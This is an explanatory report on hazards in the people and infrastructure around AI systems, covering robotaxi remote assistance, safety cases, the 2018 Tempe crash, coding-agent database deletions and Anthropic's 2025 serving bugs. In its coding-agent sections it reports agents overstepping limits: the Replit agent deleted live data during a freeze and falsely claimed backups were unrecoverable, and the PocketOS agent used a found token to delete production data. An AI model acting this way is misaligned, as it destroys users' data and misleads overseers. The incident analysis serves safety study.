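# Hazards from the people and infrastructure that operate AI systems

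## Who operates an AI system, and what a safety argument says about them

An AI system in service consists of more than a model. Engineers fit the model into a product, a chain of software delivers new versions of it, staff answer its requests for help or read the alerts it generates, and other staff step in after a failure. An operational hazard is a source of harm that lies in these people, their procedures or their infrastructure, and not in the model itself. The operating company is the organisation that runs the system in service. ("Operator" alone is ambiguous, since some sources use it for a company and others for a person at a desk.)

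Driverless taxis are the clearest example of this arrangement, because a few people support many vehicles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one worker for every 43 vehicles. The fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

### One robotaxi trip

Well before a self-driving car picks up a rider, an integrator has fitted sensors and computers to a vehicle that another manufacturer may have built. An integrator is the organisation that connects an AI system to a product, its tools, its permissions and its other safeguards. In this case, it also decides what happens to the vehicle's existing safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. The car's current driving software was installed through a deployment pipeline, which is the steps and software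 used to test, release and, if necessary, withdraw a new version.

The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that now does the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016, and robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level 4. At that level the ADS performs the whole driving task, but only within its operational design domain, the places, weather and hours its makers designed it for. If it cannot go on, it must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. The California DMV's rulebook, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that a Level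 3 system, by contrast, needs a person ready to take over because it may sometimes pull itself over but cannot guarantee it, for example on a bridge with no shoulder.

If a delivery van blocks the lane, a Waymo vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) can send a request to a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives the vehicle information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the procedure in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. The request travels over a wireless data link, which carries camera images and vehicle data to the assistant and answers back to the vehicle. Software assigns the request to a free worker certified for that kind of question. The worker answers within seconds on average, then returns to a pool to await a request from another car. McNamara wrote that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests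 before any answer arrives. The median one-way delay on the link was about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

A remote driver would deal with the van differently, by steering, accelerating and braking the car over the link.

Two more groups support the trip. Monitoring staff watch a system or review its alerts and decide whether to act. Waymo's assistants do not watch cars continuously, but Zoox, a robotaxi company that builds its own vehicles, wrote in its reply to the senator that its remote team monitors the fleet and that the company takes cars out of service if too few staff are free. The incident-response team handles crashes and failures, including communication with riders, emergency services and regulators. At Waymo, a senior unit speaks to the police and the rider, arranges towing and collects the data for official reports.

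An automated car still depends on people after it stops. In many of the incidents that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) examines, police or firefighters had to deal with a stopped car by contacting remote assistance or disabling the self-driving functions by hand. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of privately owned cars, requires a qualified person elsewhere to check why the car stopped before it drives on. That person sees the scene mainly through the car's sensors, and the car may have stopped because those sensors failed.

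### One chatbot request

Suppose someone types a question about a refund into a shop's chat window. The integrator, which is the shop or a contractor, has written the standing instructions that accompany every question, chosen which tools the model can call (a customer database, perhaps a payment system) and decided which actions need a human's approval. The question goes to servers run by the model's developer or a cloud company, where the deployment pipeline determines which version of the model answers, and with what settings and filters. A change to any of these can alter the answer even if nobody has retrained the model.

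Usually no one fills the role of the remote assistant, and the system sends its answer without a person having seen it. Monitoring staff get involved only afterwards, if an automated filter flags a conversation. A reviewer then decides whether to ignore it, close the account or tell someone outside the company. If a release goes badly, the incident-response team rolls it back and informs users.

A chatbot has no close equivalent of the minimal risk condition. The company can switch the service off, but it cannot take back an answer that a user has already acted on. One release can also reach every user within hours. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables several safeguards, or affects many vehicles or users, at once. Robotaxis are also exposed to such failures, because a whole fleet shares the same software, data link and small pool of assistants.

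### Remote assistance and remote driving

J3016 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who performs the driving task. Wendling gave the example of a car that must cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. If a person in the operations centre drives the car around it with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car counts as Level 3. If the person sends an instruction and the car carries out the manoeuvre, that is remote assistance, and the car counts as Level 4. In both cases, a person has approved a move into the oncoming lane.

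Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*, distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where human input enters the vehicle's system. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path and then acts through the steering and brakes. Human input is assistance if it enters during sensing or planning, because the automated driving system (ADS) still executes the driving, and remote driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The distinction doesn't depend on the operator's equipment. An assistant could turn a steering wheel just to indicate an object worth avoiding, and the car could treat that as information.

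Tesla told Senator Markey in March 2026 that its remote staff may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. This is remote driving by any definition. Waymo denies using remote drivers, but it has a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. The company had never used it outside training. Whether the tool counts as remote driving under Shi and colleagues' test depends on where the prompt enters the software, which Waymo did not explain in its letter.

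The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance matters technically because a remote driver needs a fast link. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for assistance. The distinction matters far more for responsibility. The companies reason that if the ADS is driving, it is responsible for safety and the assistant has only offered advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if and when they can find a safe way to do so.

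An ADS's ability to refuse an assistant's advice offers little protection in a case that Shi and colleagues describe. The assistant tells the ADS that an area is drivable although the ADS has detected an object there. The ADS may then ignore the object, and the car may leave its operational design domain and no longer be able to avoid collisions reliably. Shi and colleagues conclude that a person must then watch continuously rather than answer and return to a pool of assistants. An ADS can also check a suggested path against whatever its sensors detect in the way, but if it has asked what a signal means, it has at best a weak independent check on the reply. All seven companies assured the senator that their systems would disregard dangerous advice. His office doubts this because a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026 after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

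Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the industry divides labour in a way that leaves nobody accountable. *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists decisions that may fall to an assistant: what an obscured traffic light shows, whether a shape is a person or an optical effect, and whether a car can safely move after a crash. A mistake in any of them can kill, yet the assistant bears no responsibility because the computer is "driving", and in some American states the law then names the computer as the responsible party. Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible whenever the automated driving system is engaged, including when the system accepts bad advice, and would otherwise require a qualified human driver to take over completely. Koopman warns against blaming the assistant personally, since companies could use low-paid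 staff to absorb the blame for a system's faults.

Australia's National Transport Commission reached a similar allocation of responsibility by different reasoning. Its consultation paper, *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024), notes that a duty to keep the automated driving system (ADS) safe leaves a gap during remote driving, when the ADS may not be engaged. Its main proposal is to make the company behind the ADS responsible for remote operation of either kind, even where a contractor supplies the staff, and to give the individual worker a lesser duty of care.

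Legal responsibility is a poor guide to what a safety engineer has to analyse. A remote assistant's reply is an input that can move a car into danger, whoever is legally responsible for it. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the question is whether the robotaxi and the remote assistant together are acceptably safe.

### The parts of a safety argument

A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured set of claims and supporting evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that international regulation requires one before an automated vehicle can obtain type approval, and the industry standard UL 4600 sets out what one should cover. As *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains, a broad claim is usually split into sub-claims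 until evidence can support each one directly, and the argument gives the reasoning that connects them. Such arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion more credible but don't guarantee it.

A small example, with invented figures, shows the parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The robotaxi service is acceptably safe in one named city. |
| Sub-claim about the vehicle | The ADS drives safely there and reaches a minimal risk condition when it cannot continue. |
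| Evidence about the vehicle | Crash records, simulations and track tests of stopping. |
| Sub-claim about the staff | Remote assistants' answers very rarely lead a car into danger. |
| Evidence about the staff | In tests, assistants answered 99.8% of requests correctly, and the ADS rejected 95% of wrong answers that testers had planted. |
| Assumption | The ADS rejects assistants' real mistakes as often as it rejected the planted ones. |
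| Defeater | Assistants make most of their mistakes on scenes that the ADS cannot interpret either. |

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. The one in the table is a reason to doubt that the two test results support the sub-claim, even if both results are correct. If assistants answer *N* requests a day, err at a rate *e*, and the ADS rejects a share *r* of the errors, then the cars accept *N* × *e* × (1 − *r*) wrong answers a day. With 10,000 requests, the test figures give 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.05, or one wrong answer a day. If the ADS rejects only half of the real mistakes, the cars accept ten. Not every accepted error causes a crash, but the exposure is ten times what the test figures imply.

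Outsiders cannot do this calculation for a real fleet. They lack even *N*, because all seven companies declined to tell Senator Markey how often their assistants intervene.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that the company keep a written record of the reason for raising such a defeater, the assumptions behind it and its possible severity. The record matters most when reviewers dismiss a defeater, because others can then inspect their reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change.

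Assumptions cause particular trouble when several organisations share the work. MISRA, a British-based consortium that writes guidelines for vehicle software, sketches a safety argument in *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) with separate claims for the vehicle, its occupants and the supporting services. The third claim is that the supporting services do not undermine the vehicle's ability to avoid harm. MISRA warns that all three claims can be true while the argument's overall claim is false, because one party has assumed something false about another's work. No single organisation is responsible for checking these assumptions across road transport as a whole.

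### Three ways operations enter the argument

A safety argument can treat the people and infrastructure that operate an AI system as hazards to identify. The Australian paper lists an unstable link, a cyberattack, a power cut at the remote centre, and a tired or untrained worker. If nobody lists a hazard, the argument contains no claim or evidence about it but can still look complete. Avoiding this requires a wider search for hazards, including staff who do their job as instructed and still cause harm.

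They can also appear as a mitigation, meaning anything relied on in the argument to prevent a hazard from causing harm or to limit the harm. Wagner and Carlan argue that engineering alone will not control the risks of machine-learning systems, and that companies also need operational controls such as restricted routes, preventive maintenance and, during testing, safety drivers. Each control has its own failure rate, and the danger is that the argument is based on an assumed rate that nobody has measured. Aurora tries to avoid relying on its assistants in this way. It requires its trucks to remain safe if no assistant responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. If an assistant promptly and confidently gives a wrong answer, Aurora relies on the truck's ability to reject the advice.

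Operations also supply evidence, such as logs, staff test scores, audits and crash reports, which can be wrong because the people and systems it passes through have limits. Wagner and Carlan caution that a process audit measures an operation's inputs, not its results, so they also demand indicators drawn from the system's behaviour in service. In 2025 the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote programme, examining training, daily practice and whether the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that the company follows the industry's guidance. This is useful evidence that the procedures exist and that staff follow them, but it does not establish how often remote assistants give wrong answers.

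One worker can be a hazard, a mitigation and a source of evidence within a minute. An assistant who misreads a signal is a hazard, but the same assistant is a mitigation when freeing a car stuck across a junction, and the company may later use the log of the session as evidence of how reliable its assistants are. The same is true of a reviewer who reads flagged chatbot conversations. The reviewer may wrongly close an account or miss a threat, the safety argument may depend on the reviewer to catch what the filters let through, and the reviewer's verdicts may feed into the statistics the company uses to judge those filters. If the verdicts are too lenient, the statistics will make both the filters and the reviewer look better than they are.

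## Integrators who remove or omit a safeguard: Tempe 2018 and coding agents in 2025

A company that builds an AI system into an existing product inherits the product's safeguards and can switch them off. Uber switched off safeguards in the Volvo XC90 that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Its Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own automated driving system (ADS) and was testing it on public roads with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph.

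### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence of events.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down at a phone. |
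| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The ADS classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. The car is doing 44 mph. |
| 5.2 | The ADS reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object, and the predicted path between standing still and travelling along the next lane. |
| 2.6 | The ADS classifies her as a bicycle. |
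| 1.5 | The classification returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane. The ADS plans to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | The ADS classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay on emergency action begins. |
| About 1 | The driver looks up. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The ADS sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown. |
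| 0.02 | The driver turns the wheel. |

The sensors detected Herzberg in ample time, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never had a track of someone walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also had not allowed it to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. The company knew that jaywalkers would appear, since its training course for safety drivers included mock encounters with them.

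Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. It defined an emergency as a hazard that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.71 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the ADS waited one second before responding, which let it check that the hazard was real and gave the driver a chance to act. It did not warn the driver when the delay began. If the braking Uber permitted could still prevent a crash after the delay, the ADS applied it. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe.

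Removing the delay would not have been enough. The ADS could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and it had 1.2 seconds left. Braking immediately at that rate could have cut the car's speed by roughly ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph. Uber later removed the delay, let braking increase by up to 20 m/s² each second, and allowed the system to brake to reduce the force of a crash.

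The XC90 came from the factory with another system that might have braked, Volvo's City Safety, which warns of obstacles ahead, including pedestrians and cyclists, and brakes if the driver does nothing. It switched off whenever Uber's ADS took over from the driver. Volvo had made this possible, and both companies gave technical reasons for it. The two sets of radars shared frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

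Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The real car was also travelling at about 44 mph, and City Safety could respond to pedestrians only up to 43 mph. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Together the two tests make it likely that City Safety would at least have made the crash less severe.

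A safety argument for the unmodified Volvo could have credited City Safety as a mitigation, but Uber removed it and put a weaker substitute in its place. Uber later resolved the technical conflict, before it resumed testing in December 2018, by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority.

### The safety driver as the last safeguard

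With City Safety off and the ADS designed to wait, an emergency stop depended on the driver. Uber had recently increased that dependence by removing a second employee from its test cars. Until autumn 2017, this employee sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that simplified the logging and gave the task to the driver. It told investigators that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB considered the second employee a safeguard who could spot hazards and whose presence reminded the driver to pay attention.

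The driver in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, the driver looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

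The research that the NTSB reviewed gives reason to expect lapses like this, so one employee's misconduct is probably not the whole explanation. Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor a system that seldom fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants and in air traffic control, and accident investigators found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. It tends to get worse as the automation gets better, because people who rarely meet a failure become poor at noticing one. The Tempe driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

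A company therefore cannot show that its road tests will stay safe just by showing that its safety drivers caught nearly every error in the first months. Errors were frequent in those months, which kept the drivers alert. Once the software improves, the same drivers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

Every Uber test car had a camera pointed at the driver, so the company could have measured how often drivers were inattentive. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so little checking, the true number was probably higher. In a safety argument, those cases would have been a defeater for the claim that drivers stay attentive, but Uber treated them as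 disciplinary matters. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe driver, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of road testing. The board also cited Herzberg's decision to cross the road where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and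 installed cameras that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

Each of Uber's decisions had a plausible reason. False alarms were a real danger, the radars interfered with each other, and the tablet made logging easier. But the braking delay, the loss of City Safety and the empty passenger seat all relied on the same driver to compensate. Assessing the three changes separately would have counted that driver's attention as three safeguards, though a single distraction removed all of them.

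### Replit, July 2025: one database for testing and live use

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write software and run commands. The safeguard that corresponds to a car's brakes is a limit on what the agent can access. Replit is a platform where people build applications by describing them in ordinary language. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles.

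Software teams normally keep a production database, which holds real customers' data, separate from a development database, where a mistake does little harm. On Replit, the preview and live versions of Lemkin's app shared a single database, which the agent could access directly while building. Lemkin had assumed the two were separate. Anyone arguing that the system was safe would have cited that separation first, but Replit had never provided it. Customers who build an app by describing it have little reason to ask how many databases it uses.

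Lemkin also thought that a freeze offered protection. The agent had instructions to change nothing without human approval, and Lemkin had repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during the freeze. Such a freeze is only text in the model's input. It may make a destructive command less likely, but no separate mechanism stops one. If the agent issues a valid command with a valid credential, the database executes it. An enforceable freeze has to be implemented outside the model, for instance by removing the credential's permission to make changes. SaaStr found that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible, and reported that the agent had also kept changing code during freezes.

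After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it manually. SaaStr noted that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent also produced a much-quoted confession that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the same model had just given false information about the backups.

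Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within days. The main one was automatic separation of development from production "to prevent this categorically" (quoted by Tom's Hardware). Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and promised a mode that would let customers plan with the agent without letting it change the app. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

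Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases*, describes a much stronger safeguard than an instruction. The agent can read production data through a read-only copy, so it cannot change that data whatever text the model produces. The agent's work can still affect live data in some cases. When a customer publishes an app, structural changes that the agent made in development are also applied to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but if the customer does not confirm that a column was only renamed, the column's data is lost. Customers can also connect a database that Replit does not manage, and would then have to separate development from production themselves. Replit shut down its older shared databases only on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the incident.

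A safety argument for such a platform should therefore be based on the agent having no credentials that can alter this customer's live data. Engineers can test this by attempting a harmless change with the agent's credentials and confirming that the database rejects it. They have no comparable test for whether the agent will respect a freeze, because it could comply in every trial and still violate the freeze in the next unusual situation.

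### Amazon and the Kiro coding tool, December 2025

Replit's customer was an outsider experimenting with a new product, whereas Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had established rules on who could change a live system. In December 2025, AWS's own engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used, according to The Standard's summary of a February 2026 Financial Times story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which would normally have been required.

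Amazon responded publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon said the event had affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the interruption brief without giving a duration, and said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". It also disclosed that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

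The accounts differ more over who was to blame than over how the outages happened. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". On either account, anyone arguing that the system was safe would have relied on two safeguards, a narrowly defined role and a colleague's approval. Amazon had defined the role too broadly and had not required approval for this change. The Stack, citing the Financial Times report, quoted a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

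Without Kiro's logs and the engineer's instructions, we can't tell whether an engineer with the same permissions, working by hand, would have deleted the environment. The incident is good evidence that an agent can inherit too much authority from the person using it, though it gives little indication of how often agents misuse that authority.

### PocketOS, April 2026: a token found on a developer's machine

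A deletion in 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and its hosting provider published accounts. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates it to 24 April. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some customers could not operate without the software.

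The agent had been working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the system, when it ran into a credential problem. It then found a long-lived access token on the developer's machine. According to Crane, the token was for managing web domains but carried authority over everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider, and Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume through Railway's programming interface (API). That one command removed both the database and its volume-level backups, a common-cause failure in the recovery plan.

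Railway had a safeguard for this. A customer who deleted a volume through the website's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explained that the API instead deleted volumes immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had lost a volume through the API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that such deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The documentation also warned of this. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway closed the gap and recovered PocketOS's data.

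PocketOS could have argued that its agent was confined to staging, and Railway that customers had two days to undo a deletion. Each claim was true of the route the company had in mind, but not of an agent in staging that used a production token to call Railway's API. MISRA warned about this kind of mismatch between organisations. PocketOS had left the token within the agent's reach, and Railway had given the token excessive authority and omitted the two-day delay from the API. A safety argument covering both companies would have had to trace every credential on the developer's machine to the actions it allowed.

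### Whether these are ordinary engineering errors

Amazon's reply raises an objection to treating any of this as an AI hazard. Overbroad permissions and shared databases caused damage long before language models existed, and a tired engineer typing into the wrong window could have deleted any of these systems. Abdelwahab made a similar point about PocketOS, saying that Railway's API gave the agent the same answer "a CI job would have" received. A CI job is an automated script that tests and releases software. Separate databases, narrow permissions, delayed deletion and a second approver are conventional remedies that would also protect against careless people.

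The objection is largely right about Tempe. Disabling a safety device, cutting staff and failing to supervise the remaining employee are familiar from other industries, so the NTSB could draw on decades of research into complacency. The braking delay is closer to an AI-specific problem, because Uber added it to handle the false alarms it expected from software that had to interpret a street scene.

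The comparison between a coding agent and a script is weaker. A script uses the credential its author supplied to run commands its author wrote, so an engineer can list those commands in advance. The PocketOS agent ran into an obstacle, found a different credential and issued a command that nobody had planned. An engineer listing such an agent's possible actions has to include everything permitted by any credential it can reach. A token with too many permissions that sat on a disk for months without causing harm becomes a hazard when an agent starts work on the same machine.

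People can improvise too, but most hesitate before deleting something they do not recognise. When Railway (2026) announced the change to its API, it observed that agents move faster than humans, take more turns and lack the same intuition. Instant deletion had been tolerable as long as a careful person or a reviewed script was behind each request, but that assumption failed when agents began using the API. The Replit agent also appeared to accept a freeze expressed in English, which a script cannot do, and assured its user that the backups were gone, which a faulty script does not usually do.

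There is little evidence on whether agents cause such damage more often than people do. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did harm with no attacker involved. But Cyera sells protection against such incidents, and a count of failures is hard to interpret without the number of tasks that agents completed safely or a matching count for human engineers. Incidents are still reported with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server, though that case is thinly documented.

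A test from November 2026 bears more directly on permissions as a safeguard. *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), from PostgresAI, a company that sells database tools, reports that leading models acting alone broke live PostgreSQL databases 13 times. The company then divided the work. One AI model drafted each change and rehearsed it on a copy of the database, another reviewed the request and the rehearsal results, and only a program with no AI in it could change the live database. This arrangement blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7% of the safe ones.

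The result favours the vendor's own product, and 13 cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the cases are independent, one miss in 13 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 36%. The reviewer is also an AI model and may misread a change for the same reason as the model that drafted it. A safety argument that relies on a second approver, human or AI, needs evidence of how often that approver catches the first one's real mistakes.

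## Releases that changed a chatbot's behaviour: Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Most of the evidence in a chatbot's safety argument comes from tests the company ran before release. The results apply to users only if they are using the system the company tested, or one that behaves like it. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each described releases after which their chatbots behaved worse, often without anyone having retrained the model.

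### From the tested model to the user's answer

Training produces a set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds to text. The company then puts a system prompt, its standing instructions, in front of each user's message. A router sends the combined text to one of many groups of servers. A compiler has already translated the model's calculations into instructions for each kind of chip. The chip computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and sampling code picks one. This repeats until the answer is complete. Separate programs called classifiers may screen the exchange for dangerous content.

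Any of these steps can differ from the one used in the test. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) lists three kinds of chip that run its Claude models: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic wants the same quality whichever way customers reach them, so it must validate each infrastructure change on all platforms and configurations.

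The system prompt can also make a chatbot safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the prompt on claude.ai, its consumer site, largely dealt with some regressions on suicide, self-harm and child safety. Tests that include this prompt are therefore poor evidence of how the same model behaves in another company's product with different instructions.

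Companies try to limit the damage from a bad release with a staged rollout. They give the new version to a small "canary" group first and widen access if they see no trouble. In an A/B test, they also compare that group with users of the old version. If something goes wrong later, they roll back to the previous version. To do that, they need to know which change to reverse, which is harder when several faults are live at once, as three were at Anthropic in August 2025.

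### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs, August and September 2025

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, when the fix started to go out | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Servers produced corrupted text | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
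| Sampling code dropped likely tokens | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) to 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

The routing fault began while Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. It sent some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, sent many more requests there, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and fewer than 0.0004% on Google's.

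The average share of requests misrouted is a poor measure of this fault because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation reached the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 messages each and the router misdirects 0.8% of them, or 400 messages. Those 400 would average less than one per user if scattered at random, but with perfectly sticky routing they could be every message from just eight users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted.

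The corrupted text came from a misconfigured speed optimisation on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The sampling fault traces back to a bug that Anthropic found in December 2024. Claude's sampling code normally chooses from only the most likely tokens, taking enough of them for their combined probability to reach 0.99 or 0.999, but on TPUs it sometimes dropped the most likely token. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, and the two sets of operations could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed.

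It had also been hiding a different bug. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the code used an approximate method that was supposed to make errors only among the least likely ones. For some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and some model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The fault could also depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

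Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and small canary groups, but its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still earn full marks. Another may be that the drop in scores was too small to detect. For example, a model might score 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions. If the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests and turned half of those answers from right to wrong, the score would fall by 0.4 points, while chance alone moves it by about 1.8 points from run to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, engineers would need roughly 160,000 questions before the change and as many after it. A test that bypassed the faulty router would miss the fault however many questions it used.

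Users' complaints gave Anthropic the evidence it had lacked, but the company had trouble interpreting them. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Later ones contradicted each other, because each fault had its own symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company could not readily match them to recent changes and did not immediately suspect the load balancer. On 9 September Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that two faults were fixed, and thanked users for their detailed reports. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of models that the second fault had affected.

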